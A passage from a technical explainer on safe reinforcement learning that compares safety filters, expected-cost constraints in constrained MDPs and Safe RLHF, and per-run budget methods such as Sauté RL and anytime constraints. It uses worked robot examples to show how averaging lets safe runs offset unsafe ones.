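These bounds depend on the number of interventions, but S-3PO constrains their size, which can be small even when interventions are frequent. Suppose the line robot starts every run at position 9 and proposes a move of 1.001. The filter shortens the move to 1, for an imaginary cost of 0.001. If the policy then stays put, the mean highest cost is also 0.001, even though the filter intervenes on every run and the robot would go over the drop every time without it.

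A small mean does limit how far the robot first strays. When the filter intervenes in a safe state, the replacement action leads to an index of zero or lower, so the rejected proposal would have led to an index no higher than the imaginary cost. That index is the first unsafe one in the unfiltered run. If the mean highest imaginary cost is 0.001, then by Markov's inequality, the robot's first step outside the safe set takes the index to 0.1 or higher in at most 1% of runs.

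How reassuring this is depends on what lies just outside the safe set. If there is a drop at the edge, crossing it at all is fatal. A robot avoiding obstacles has some room if its safety index includes a margin. If the margin is 0.1 metres and the index is 0.001 as the robot approaches an obstacle, the robot is still at least 0.099 metres further away than the user's minimum distance.

The larger problem is that the policy has no experience of unsafe states, because the filter kept the robot out of them throughout training. At 10.001, a neural network may propose moving back, as it probably would just inside the edge, or it may propose moving forward another 3. The imaginary cost measures only the first excess and doesn't limit later ones.

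Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that SCPO's guarantee holds only in expectation and that violations remain possible in deployment. A follow-up, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), constrains a high-probability upper bound on the highest cost instead of the expected highest cost. This addresses rare, large costs, but with any limit of 0.001 or more, the method would still accept the policy that proposes 1.001 on every run.

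A designer who cares how often the filter intervenes can set the cost to 1 when it intervenes and 0 otherwise. The mean of the highest cost in a run is then exactly the probability that the filter intervenes at least once, making the filtered and unfiltered runs diverge. SCPO's construction would work unchanged, but like any constant penalty, this cost does not reflect how unsafe a proposed action was.

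### SAILR treats an intervention as the end of the run

SAILR, the method by Wagener and colleagues, also penalises every intervention equally. It builds the constraint into an altered version of the task, so it does not need a constrained learning algorithm.

SAILR needs a backup policy μ, such as full braking, and an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the risk of becoming unsafe if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows μ. It compares this with Q̄(s, μ), the risk of following μ straight away, and intervenes if the proposal adds more than a threshold η:

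Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η.

If the backup has a 2% risk and the proposed action a 5% risk, the proposal adds 3 percentage points, so a filter with a 1-point threshold would intervene. If failure is already certain, both risks are 100%, so the proposal adds no risk and the rule lets the policy act. A rule based on total risk would keep intervening even though the backup could no longer help.

Training repeats these steps:

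1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm supplies a policy.
2. The robot runs that policy, and the backup takes over whenever the rule calls for it.
3. SAILR edits the record of each run. At the first intervention, it keeps the action that the policy proposed, assigns it a penalty, and discards everything after it. For the learner, the run ends there, with no further reward.
4. The learning algorithm improves the policy using the edited records. SAILR may also use the original records to improve its risk estimate.

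The robot never experiences the consequences of the unsafe action, but in the altered task the learner receives the penalty and loses all future reward when it proposes an unsafe action.

### SAILR's safety theorem

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent can't leave an unsafe state or earn reward there, and that the penalty is −1. It also allows the risk estimate, Q̄, to be somewhat too low. For any action in a safe state, Q̄ may be at most σ below the discounted average of its estimates for the next state under the backup.

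Suppose training finds a policy whose expected reward in the altered task is within ε of the best possible. When that policy runs without interventions,

risk of becoming unsafe ≤ Q̄(μ) + min{σ + η, 2γ} / (1 − γ) + ε,

where Q̄(μ) is the estimated risk of following the backup from the start. Both risks are discounted, so late failures count for less.

The theorem also compares the policy's reward with that of any other policy π*:

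reward of π* − reward of the trained policy ≤ 2P(π*) / (1 − γ) + ε,

where P(π*) is the discounted probability that π* would trigger an intervention.

If the risk estimate is exact and both σ and η are zero, the safety bound simplifies to the backup's risk plus ε. With a backup risk of 1% and an ε of 0.5%, the trained policy has a risk of at most 1.5% without any interventions. The backup only has to be safe from the starting states, and it can be useless at the task.

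The proof shows why penalising interventions is enough:

1. With interventions in place, the policy is nearly as safe as the backup, because no action that the rule allows adds more than η to the estimated risk. These additions can accumulate over a run, which is why the bound divides σ + η by 1 − γ.
2. Removing the interventions adds at most the probability that the policy would have triggered one. This is the discounted version of the bound on how often the runs part.
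3. A nearly optimal policy rarely triggers one. Take any policy that sometimes does, and replace each offending proposal with an action that the rule allows. The new policy avoids every penalty, and it loses no other reward because rewards are never negative. Its total is therefore higher by at least the penalty times the probability of an intervention. If the original policy is within ε of the best, that probability can be at most ε divided by the size of the penalty, and with a penalty of −1 it is at most ε.

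The guarantee is hard to obtain in practice because ε is measured in units of total reward. With γ = 0.99, that total can be as high as 100, so an ε of 0.005 means falling short of the best possible reward by no more than 0.005% of the full range. A policy that falls short by 1% has an ε of 1, which makes the bound useless. ε is also hard to know for a neural network, since nobody knows the best possible reward.

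The threshold matters just as much. Wagener and colleagues used η = 0.08 with a learned risk estimate for a simple robot, and η = 0.2 for a running one. With γ = 0.99, these thresholds add 8 and 20 to a bound on a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so their theorem provides no guarantee for those experiments. For the simple robot, they also used η = 0 with a model-based estimate, and in that case the bound can be informative if the model is accurate.

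For the same ε, a larger penalty reduces the allowed probability of an intervention but loosens the reward bound. Wagener and colleagues also warn that very large penalties can make learning unstable. They used a penalty of −2 for the simple robot and −0.1 for the running one. With −0.1, the last term of the safety bound becomes 10ε.

### Every state needs an action that the rule allows

A filter can replace every offending proposal only if some action is allowed in each state where its rule might intervene. SAILR's rule always allows at least one, because the action with the lowest estimated risk cannot be riskier than the backup's average, but other rules may allow none.

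Wagener and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can choose between a safe state with no reward and a trap with a reward of 1. Every action in the trap leads to an unsafe state, so the filter always intervenes there. With a penalty of −1 and γ = 0.99, entering the trap is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, while staying in the safe state is worth 0. The best policy in the altered task therefore enters the trap on every run, where the robot always becomes unsafe unless the filter is there to hand control to the backup.

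In this example, a penalty of −2 would change the decision. But if the trap closes only after 500 steps, discounting reduces even a penalty of −100 to about −0.66, and the policy still enters the trap. A rule that looks only one step ahead can easily create such traps, because by the time it detects the danger, no action may be safe. Wagener and colleagues suspect that this is why a one-step rule in their experiments prevented every violation during training but produced a policy that was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed.

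## What constrained reinforcement learning averages over

A designer using SAILR must choose the penalty's size in advance, and the trap shows what can happen if it is too small. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a budget for the expected cost, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training to meet that budget. How much safety this gives depends on what the expected cost averages over, because low costs in one part of the average can offset high costs in another.

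### The problem and its Lagrangian

The aim in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the budget. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, write the problem as

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γ_cᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and γ and γ_c are their discount factors.

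The usual way to solve it is to combine reward and cost in a single function, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d).

The multiplier λ is zero or positive and sets how much each unit of cost lowers L. Each policy's score is the lowest value L can take as λ varies, and the solution is the policy with the highest score. If a policy exceeds the budget, raising λ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy stays within the budget, its score is its expected reward.

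Primal-dual algorithms, which Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, describe as the preferred kind in practice, search for this solution by repeating three steps:

1. Estimate the expected reward and cost of the current policy.
2. Change the policy slightly to increase the expected reward minus λ times the expected cost.
3. Update the price to λ + β × (expected cost − d), or to zero if that is negative. Here β is a step size.

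The Lagrange multiplier on the safety constraint rises when the policy's expected cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Its updates depend only on the expected cost, not on how that cost is distributed across runs.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut along a busy road, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 2, or a detour with no reward and no cost. If the budget for expected cost is 1, the best policy takes the shortcut on half of its trips, for an expected reward of 0.5. This policy meets the budget on average, but every trip along the road has twice the budgeted cost. The Lagrange multiplier on cost is ½, which makes the shortcut worth 1 − ½ × 2 = 0, the same as the detour. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the best policy in a CMDP is generally random like this one, which is not true of ordinary MDPs.

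### Branches of a run

Chance events during a run can split the budget unevenly. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot through one of two doors. Behind the left door, the way is clear and the cost is 0. Behind the right door, the robot can choose a slow route with a cost of 0 or a fast one with a cost of 1. With a budget of 0.5, it may take the fast route whenever it goes through the right door, because the mean cost is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. If every run started behind the right door, the same budget would allow the fast route only half the time. The zero-cost runs through the left door offset the runs through the right door in the average, although no single run includes both.

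Most methods for solving MDPs rely on Bellman's principle that a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that this principle can fail under a constraint on expected values.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through Haviv's example. The system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, in expectation. With probability one half, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the controller does. Otherwise, it reaches a state where the controller chooses between actions a and b. Action b earns twice as much as a and leads to a region where the system spends 10% of its time in bad states.

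From the start, choosing b gives ½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit, so the controller has to choose a. If the system had started at the choice, b would have been within the limit and the better action. The 20% from the region the system did not enter still counts toward the limit, so the most allowed at the choice is r = 5%, the solution of ½ × 20% + ½ × r = 12.5%.

The allowance can also grow, which is more worrying for safety. Chong and colleagues describe someone who wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time in expectation. If they lose the lottery and live modestly, they are broke 20% of the time. Suppose they have a one in a thousand chance of winning, and would then squander everything and be broke all the time. The expected share rises only from 20% to 20.08%, so the constraint doesn't stop a winner from squandering the money. An expected constraint restricts the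 policy less in rarer situations, and emergencies are usually rare.

The constraint can instead apply to each run separately. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, require the long-run average cost to stay below a limit with probability one. They state that this is equivalent to the expected constraint for certain classes of MDPs, but that the two constraints allow different policies in many nontrivial problems.

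Constraining the long-run average cost of individual runs has the same effect as constraining its mean over runs if the policy's choices depend only on the present state and every run ends up moving around the same group of states. Chance events then average out over a long run, so almost every run has the same average cost, which is also the mean over runs.

The expected average cost can differ from the average cost of a single run when runs settle in different places. Suppose a robot patrols two rooms with costs of 0 and 2 per step, and the budget is 1 per step. A policy that tosses a coin once and stays in the chosen room forever has a mean cost of 1, but half of its runs have an average cost of 2. If the robot can walk between the rooms, it can switch rooms with a small probability at each step. It then spends about half its time in each, so almost every run averages 1. If the doors lock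 behind it, only staying in the room with cost 0 satisfies the constraint on every run.

Ross and Varadarajan prove that policies that depend only on the present state can come close to the best possible reward under their constraint if some policy can take the system from any state to any other. They extend this result in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* to systems where some states cannot be reached from others.

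Haviv recommends constraints on each run because they do not break Bellman's principle. But in his example no policy can satisfy such a constraint, because half of the runs enter the region with 20% bad states. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest constraining only what the controller's decisions can affect. This would allow action b, and it is a sensible way to choose between a and b. But a user who needs at most 12.5% bad states on every run should still find out that this system cannot provide that.

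*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) restores Bellman's principle by adding the remaining allowance to the state. At each step, the controller chooses an action and an allowance for each possible next state. If the constraint is on the expected cost, the cost of the step plus the mean of the new allowances must stay within the current allowance. In the example with two doors, an allowance of 0.5 can become 0 behind the left door and 1 behind the right. The original plan now remains optimal partway through a run, but a low cost on one branch can still offset a high cost on another.

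### Starting states

The starting state is also random. A policy's expected cost is the average of its expected costs from each starting state, weighted by how often runs start there, so a policy can meet the budget and still be unsafe from some starting states.

Ma and colleagues use the example of emergency braking, where a car may start too close to an obstacle to stop. Suppose this is true of a tenth of all starts, each crash has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.2. The unavoidable crashes use up half of the budget. The policy can still meet the constraint if it also crashes on one in nine of the starts from which it could have stopped, no matter which ones.

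Their algorithm, Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), limits the expected cost from each starting state from which some policy could meet the limit. Each state gets its own multiplier λ(s), which a neural network estimates. When the expected cost from s is above d, λ(s) rises, and when it is below, λ(s) falls. In theory, there are three possible outcomes:

- λ(s) goes to zero if the policy is within the limit with room to spare.
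- λ(s) settles at a positive value if the limit is holding the policy back.
- λ(s) grows without end if no policy can meet the limit from s.

The multipliers therefore also indicate the states from which the constraint cannot be satisfied, though in practice the designer has to decide how large a multiplier counts as infinite. Ma and colleagues used a threshold of 2 in their obstacle-avoidance tasks.

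FAC was tested on two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 10% unsafe steps. In the task where a car drives to goals, PPO-Lagrangian, an ordinary Lagrangian method, averaged 9.8%, within the limit, but 47 of its 100 test episodes exceeded 10%, compared with 8 for FAC. FAC also had a lower mean, 6.1%, and a lower average reward, 7.5 compared with 11.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. A policy with a lower mean will usually exceed the limit less often, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the separate multipliers. Running PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 6% would have been a fairer comparison.

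Ma and colleagues also claim to prove, under certain assumptions, that the best reward under their constraint is at least as high as under the usual one. This can't be right in general, because they also show that when every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets their constraint meets the usual one. The best reward under the usual constraint is then at least as high, so their claim can hold only if the two best rewards are equal. The error seems to come from a lemma in which they state that minimising a jointly convex function over one variable leaves a concave function of the other. The result is actually convex. For example, minimising x² + y² over y leaves x².

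The limit for each state still applies to an average over the runs that start there. If the delivery robot always starts from the same depot, FAC's constraint is the same as the usual one, and the robot may still take the shortcut on half of its trips.

### Steps within a run

Discounting gives early steps more weight, which is why late falls counted for so little in SAILR's constraint. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is safe for the first 500 steps of a 1,000-step episode and unsafe for the last 500 has a discounted cost of about 0.65. A robot that is unsafe only at the first step has a cost of 1. A budget of 0.7 would accept the first robot and reject the second.

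The designer can reduce this effect by using a higher discount factor for costs than for rewards, which the formulation in Ma and colleagues allows. With γ_c = 0.999, a violation at step 500 keeps 61% of its weight instead of less than 1%.

A long-run average cost, as considered by Haviv and by Ross and Varadarajan, can fail to reflect early unsafe behavior. If a robot is unsafe for its first 10,000 steps and safe afterward, its average cost tends to zero as the run gets longer. Even requiring the constraint on average cost to hold with probability one would allow this on every run.

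### Rounds of training

Many guarantees for primal-dual algorithms average over the policies that the algorithms produce during training. Suppose the delivery robot's expected cost alternates between 2 and 0 from one training round to the next. The mean is 1, which meets the budget, but the expected cost exceeds the budget in every other round.

The Lagrangian method can cause this pattern. Suppose that β is 0.1, the multiplier starts at 0.45, and the robot follows the best policy for the current multiplier in each round. The shortcut is worth 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1, so the robot always takes it. Its cost of 2 is over budget, so the multiplier rises to 0.55. The shortcut is now worth −0.1, so the robot always takes the detour, and the multiplier falls back to 0.45. The multiplier keeps alternating between these two values and never settles at the correct value, 0.5. Even at 0.5, every mix of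 shortcuts and detours would be equally good, so the multiplier alone would not make the robot take the shortcut half the time.

A common remedy is to reward the policy for being random. The bonus is a weight τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. The best policy for a price λ then takes the shortcut with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 2λ)/τ)),

which changes smoothly with the price. This is how the two versions behave with τ = 0.1:

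| Round | Price without bonus | Expected cost | Price with bonus | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.450 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.496 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

In most problems, the bonus moves the solution slightly away from the true optimum, so a more accurate solution needs a smaller bonus.

Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways of adding up the violations over K rounds:

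- The weak total is the sum of (expected cost − d). Rounds under budget cancel rounds over budget.
- The strong total is the sum of max{expected cost − d, 0}. Nothing cancels.

For costs of 2, 0, 2 and 0, the weak total is 0 and the strong total is 2. Müller and colleagues report that all earlier guarantees for efficient primal-dual algorithms concerned weak totals. They tested a standard algorithm on a small random CMDP with five states, five actions and episodes of five steps, where the reward conflicted with the constraint. The algorithm oscillated and kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran. Changing the learning rate changed the speed of the oscillations but did not make them smaller. Their own algorithm, which adds an entropy bonus and pulls the multipliers towards zero, gradually stopped oscillating.

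They prove that its strong total grows no faster than K^0.93, leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound on the mean violation per round then shrinks like K^(−0.07), so halving it takes about 20,000 times as many rounds. They say their algorithm does much better in practice. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced the growth to √K, so halving the bound takes only four times as many rounds. Its algorithm sets the penalty weight in each round to zero or a fixed high value, depending on whether an optimistic estimate of the cost is over the limit. To set the high value, the designer has to know how far below the limits the safest policy can stay.

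These results do not make every round safe. Müller and colleagues point out that an algorithm with no prior information about its environment cannot identify unsafe actions without trying some of them. The strong total also adds up expected costs, so individual episodes may exceed the budget even in a round that adds nothing to the total.

This cancellation can continue after training. The standard guarantee is that the budget is met by a mixture, which means storing every policy from training and drawing one at random. The guarantee does not cover the final policy. Lu and colleagues object that a policy drawn this way may violate the constraints badly once deployed. If the delivery company draws one policy for each robot and keeps it, half of its robots will take the shortcut on every trip.

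Newer algorithms guarantee that the final policy itself is close to optimal and close to meeting the constraints. The latest method by Lu and colleagues needs on the order of ε^(−3.5) policy updates for an error of ε, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. Lu and colleagues put the figure for the algorithm by Müller and colleagues at ε^(−10), so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that such guarantees cover the policy returned for deployment, not the whole learning process. They also still apply only to an average over runs. For example, the table's final policy has an expected cost of exactly 1 but takes the shortcut on half of its trips.

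### Prompts

A language model is also a policy. The state is the user's prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the trajectory is the finished response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to produce responses that people prefer. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats this training as a CMDP. It maximises a learned score for helpfulness while keeping the mean of a learned cost for harmfulness below a threshold. The mean covers all the prompts in a dataset and all the responses the model might give.

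Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show how a safe response to one prompt can offset an unsafe response to another. In their setup, a response is safe if its cost is zero or lower. If a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the mean is −2.5, so the model meets a threshold of zero even though the second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

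Unlike ISSA's imaginary cost, this cost can be negative, so a very safe response to one question can offset an unsafe response to another in the average. Making a refusal more cautious than it needs to be does not protect the person who receives the unsafe response.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) removes the credit by replacing each cost C with max{C, 0}. In each round of training, it only increases helpfulness for safe responses, but weighs helpfulness against cost for unsafe ones. The penalty on cost grows as long as unsafe responses remain, and never falls.

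They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small language models. The cost model's verdicts and GPT-4's come from partly different sets of prompts.

| Model | Method | Mean cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
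| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF comfortably met its threshold of zero, but 23% of the responses were still unsafe. RePO also lowered the mean cost, so we cannot tell from the table how much of its effect came from removing the credit and how much from a generally stronger push towards safety. In another experiment, which gives more direct evidence, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose mean cost was already below the threshold although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the expected constraint did not make the model safer, while training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

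RePO's formal goal is that every response the model could give is safe. A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so it can't reach this goal unless something blocks the unsafe sequences. The cost model is also only an estimate. RePO's training used the same cost model that produced the more favourable column in the table, and GPT-4 judged about 30% of the trained model's responses unsafe.

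*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF cannot guarantee how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and provides such a guarantee. But the constraint is still on expected harmfulness, so high confidence that the model satisfies it does not mean that a given response is probably safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

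*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores each response for safety and helpfulness without setting a budget, and gives a clearly unsafe response zero reward however helpful it is. A safe answer to one prompt therefore cannot raise the reward for an unsafe answer to another. However, training still maximises an average reward, and the reward does not limit how many responses may be unsafe.

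### Where an average is the right constraint

For some costs, the designer wants low values to compensate for high ones. If a delivery company pays for its robots' electricity by the month, the bill depends only on the total, so a robot that uses little on Monday can use more on Tuesday. With a thousand robots, that total will usually be close to a thousand times the mean for one robot. Lu and colleagues give the example of a wireless network that has to send as much data as possible while keeping its average connectivity above a target. Wear is similar if the operator replaces a part after a certain total load.

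Limiting an average can make sense even for accidents. A regulator who wants fewer injuries on a city's roads cares about the expected number across all vehicles, and an extra injury matters equally whichever vehicle causes it. Limiting the expected number is then right if the cost function weights injuries in proportion to their harm and the budget is based on an acceptable injury rate.

Averaging costs makes sense only when low costs can offset high ones. A worker's radiation exposure adds up over a year, so a week of low exposure can offset a week of high exposure. But one worker's low exposure doesn't protect a colleague who has had too much, so the designer should average over each worker's weeks but not across workers.

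When energy storage is small, it is harder to offset high use at one time with low use at another. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, consider a battery-powered radio that has to send data quickly without using more energy than its battery holds. Suppose the battery holds 1.5 units and the radio uses either 0 or 2 units per mission with equal probability. Its mean use of 1 unit is within the battery's capacity, but the battery runs out on half of the missions.

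Singh and colleagues therefore also study a stricter constraint for resources that arrive at a steady rate, in which total use may never exceed the total supply so far. They assume that every state has an action that uses less than the supply rate, and that under any policy the system can get from every state to every other. If the controller knows how the system behaves and keeps track of its past use, it can obey this limit at every moment and still come very close to the best long-run reward under the average constraint. The gap shrinks exponentially with the size of the buffer it uses to track past use.

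## Constraints that bind each trajectory

The radio's controller can stay within its stricter limit because it tracks the energy it has already used. A robot can do the same with a safety budget by tracking how much remains during each run and choosing its actions accordingly. The budget then applies to each run separately, so staying under it in one run cannot offset exceeding it in another.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

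Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, build this bookkeeping into the task itself ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented"). They require

P(c₀ + γ_c c₁ + γ_c² c₂ + … ≤ d) = 1,

where d is the budget and costs are never negative. They add a balance z to the state. It starts at z₀ = d and changes at each step to

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ_c.

Wachi and colleagues use the same running balance. The division accounts for discounting. Later costs count for less, so the same balance covers more of them.

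Suppose the budget is 1, γ_c is 0.9, and the first three steps cost 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5:

| Step | Balance before | Cost | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | (1 − 0.3)/0.9 = 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.4 | (0.78 − 0.4)/0.9 = 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.5 | (0.42 − 0.5)/0.9 = −0.09 |

The discounted total is 0.3 + 0.36 + 0.405 = 1.065, which exceeds the budget, so the balance turns negative at the third step. An action with a cost of up to about 0.42 at that step would have kept the run within budget.

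While the balance is zero or higher, the robot earns its ordinary reward. Once the balance is negative, Sauté RL replaces the reward at every remaining step with a penalty of −n. The balance cannot recover, because no cost is negative. With a budget of 1, the delivery robot whose shortcut along the busy road costs 2 would now incur the penalty every time it took that road, so with a large enough n its best policy is to always take the detour.

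All the changes are in the environment, so the learning algorithm stays the same. Sootla and colleagues implement the changes as a wrapper, which they use with five existing algorithms. The balance also lets one policy work with several budgets. When they drew the starting balance at random from 5 to 100 during training, the policies kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than policies trained only on a budget of 60.

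### What the theorem covers and what a network inherits

The main theorem covers the case where the penalty for overspending is infinite. If a policy is optimal for the altered task and has a finite expected score, it stays within the budget with probability one, and no other policy that does so earns more expected reward. A policy with any positive probability of overspending would have an infinite expected penalty, so its expected score could not be finite. The theorem does not apply when every policy has some chance of overspending, as with a robot whose slips have no upper limit.

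Training cannot use an infinite penalty, so in practice the penalty n is finite. Sootla and colleagues prove, under mild continuity conditions, that the best achievable score approaches its infinite-penalty value as n grows. This does not guarantee that the optimal policy is safe at any particular n. In their double-pendulum task, n was 200. Suppose a shortcut near the end of a run earned an extra reward of 1 and had a 0.1% chance of leaving the robot over budget for the last step. The expected penalty would be about 0.2, so the optimal policy would take the shortcut.

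In the same task, policies exceeded the budget less often as n rose from 0 to 100, but some violations returned at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary task costs lie between 0 and 1. For any n, a trained network also only approximates the optimal policy, so the theorem supports the choice of training objective but gives no guarantee for the network.

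Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times and tested each policy on 100 runs. On a task where a pendulum had to swing up within a budget of 30, the three wrapped algorithms they compared stayed within the budget on every run, while the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms exceeded it on some runs. These results are encouraging, but the researchers describe the wrapped policies as safe with probability one, which 500 runs cannot establish.

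In the harder Safety Gym tasks, a few runs exceeded the budget. The Lagrangian policies exceeded it regularly, though they performed the tasks better on average.

When the state no longer included the remaining budget, the policy in the double-pendulum task became more cautious, left much of the budget unused, and performed worse. In the pendulum swing-up task, it did nearly as well as before because all the runs started from almost the same position, so the elapsed time already gave a good estimate of the remaining budget.

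### The computational price

Sauté RL seems to turn a hard constraint into an ordinary learning problem at the price of one extra number in the state. That number can make the problem far larger, as McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show. Their anytime constraint requires the total cost so far to stay within a budget B at every step, with probability one:

P(c₁ + … + cₜ ≤ B for every t) = 1.

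Because costs can be negative, the constraint has to hold throughout the run. Suppose a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres for a trip and is due to take on 30 at a filling station near the end. Its net use would be only 30 litres, but it would run dry before reaching the station.

To see why such problems are hard, imagine a delivery robot that can carry 10 kilograms and must accept or refuse three packages, one after another. They weigh 6, 5 and 5 kilograms and earn rewards of 7, 5 and 5. The first package has the best ratio of reward to weight, but taking it leaves too little capacity for another. The robot does best by refusing it and taking the other two, for a reward of 10.

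McMahan and Zhu prove that planning under an anytime constraint is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. With two or more anytime constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies them is NP-hard.

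Constraining only the expected weight makes the problem easy to solve. The robot always takes the first package and takes the second 80% of the time. The expected load is 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 and the expected reward is 11, but the robot is overloaded whenever it takes both packages, which is on 80% of its runs.

If the robot could carry only 9.99 kilograms, its best reward under the anytime constraint would drop from 10 to 7, while its best expected reward under the expected constraint would barely change. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best reward under an anytime constraint can jump when costs or budgets change slightly, which rules out the linear programming that solves ordinary CMDPs.

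The exact method adds the cost so far to the state and allows an action only if no cost it could incur would break the budget. Any standard algorithm can then solve the enlarged problem. The running time depends on how many different totals can arise. If every cost is a whole number from 0 to 10, a run of 1,000 steps has at most 10,001 possible totals. If the costs have many decimal places, every subset of steps may give a different total, so 15 yes-or-no choices can produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals. The exact method took about a minute on a problem of that size, and each additional step can double the number of totals.

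Rounding reduces the number of possible totals. With a budget of 100 and runs of 100 steps, the planner can round every cost down to a multiple of 0.1. It then underestimates a run's total by at most 100 × 0.1 = 10, so the policy exceeds the budget by at most 10% and earns at least as much as the best policy that obeys it. In a test, problems of this length took about two seconds to solve. The costs never exceeded 1, however, so a budget of 100 could not restrict the policy, and the result is evidence only of speed.

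A designer who can't accept any overspending can plan with a slightly smaller budget, so that spending stays within the real budget despite the rounding error. The reward guarantee then refers to the smaller budget, and the packages show how much that can reduce the reward. But in separate tests with budgets of 0.1 and 10, the two versions earned similar rewards even in the worst of ten trials.

McMahan and Zhu's results imply that no efficient training method can be expected to find the best policy for every problem of this kind. These results concern the worst case, so Sauté RL may still work well on a particular robot.

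### Budgets for generated text

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies budget tracking to language models at inference time, when a trained model generates its response, so the model does not need retraining.

This kind of tracking suits text because the next state is fully determined by the text so far and the chosen token. A program that selects the tokens can track how much of a response's safety budget remains and reject continuations that would exceed it. This could block unsafe sequences to which a language model would otherwise give a small but positive probability. Because each response has its own budget, a very safe answer to one prompt cannot offset an unsafe answer to another, whereas in Safe RLHF it can.

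Any such guarantee applies only to the scores that a cost model assigns, so a harmful response with a low score still falls within the limit. The program also has to look ahead, because a sentence may become harmful only at its last word, and by then every possible ending might exceed the limit.

### A barrier learned from damage

Sauté RL learns about danger through a penalty mixed with the reward. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) learns about danger and reward separately. At each step the robot receives a damage signal D, which is 1 if something unsafe has happened and 0 otherwise. The basic version allows no damage at any time.

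The true value of the barrier B(s, a) is 0 if, after action a in state s, some way of continuing avoids all damage with probability one. It is −∞ if every continuation has some chance of damage, however small. A policy that never chooses an action with value −∞ is almost surely safe, provided it starts in a state where at least one action has value 0.

The learner begins with B = 0 everywhere. Each time the robot takes action a in state s, reaches s′ and observes damage d, the learner updates

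B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + maxₐ′ B(s′, a′).

The logarithm is 0 when there is no damage and −∞ when there is. The last term is −∞ only if the learner has already marked every action in the next state. A single bad outcome therefore marks an action permanently.

At each step, the car approaching the wall just past position 10 can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. At position 10 with speed 2, all three actions end in a crash, and the learner has marked all three once the car has tried each of them. The next time the car brakes at position 8 with speed 3, it arrives at 10 with speed 2, and the learner marks that braking action before the car hits anything. The marks spread backwards in this way until they reach states from which the car can still stop.

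### Why the barrier costs some damage

A value of −∞ can first enter the table only through log(1 − 1), so the learner cannot mark anything until the robot has been damaged at least once. Any algorithm without prior knowledge has the same limitation. Two worlds could be identical except that accelerating at position 10 is safe in one and causes a crash in the other. Until the robot accelerates there, it makes the same observations in both, so the algorithm cannot tell which world the robot is in. The robot could refuse every untried action, but then it would never discover the safe ones.

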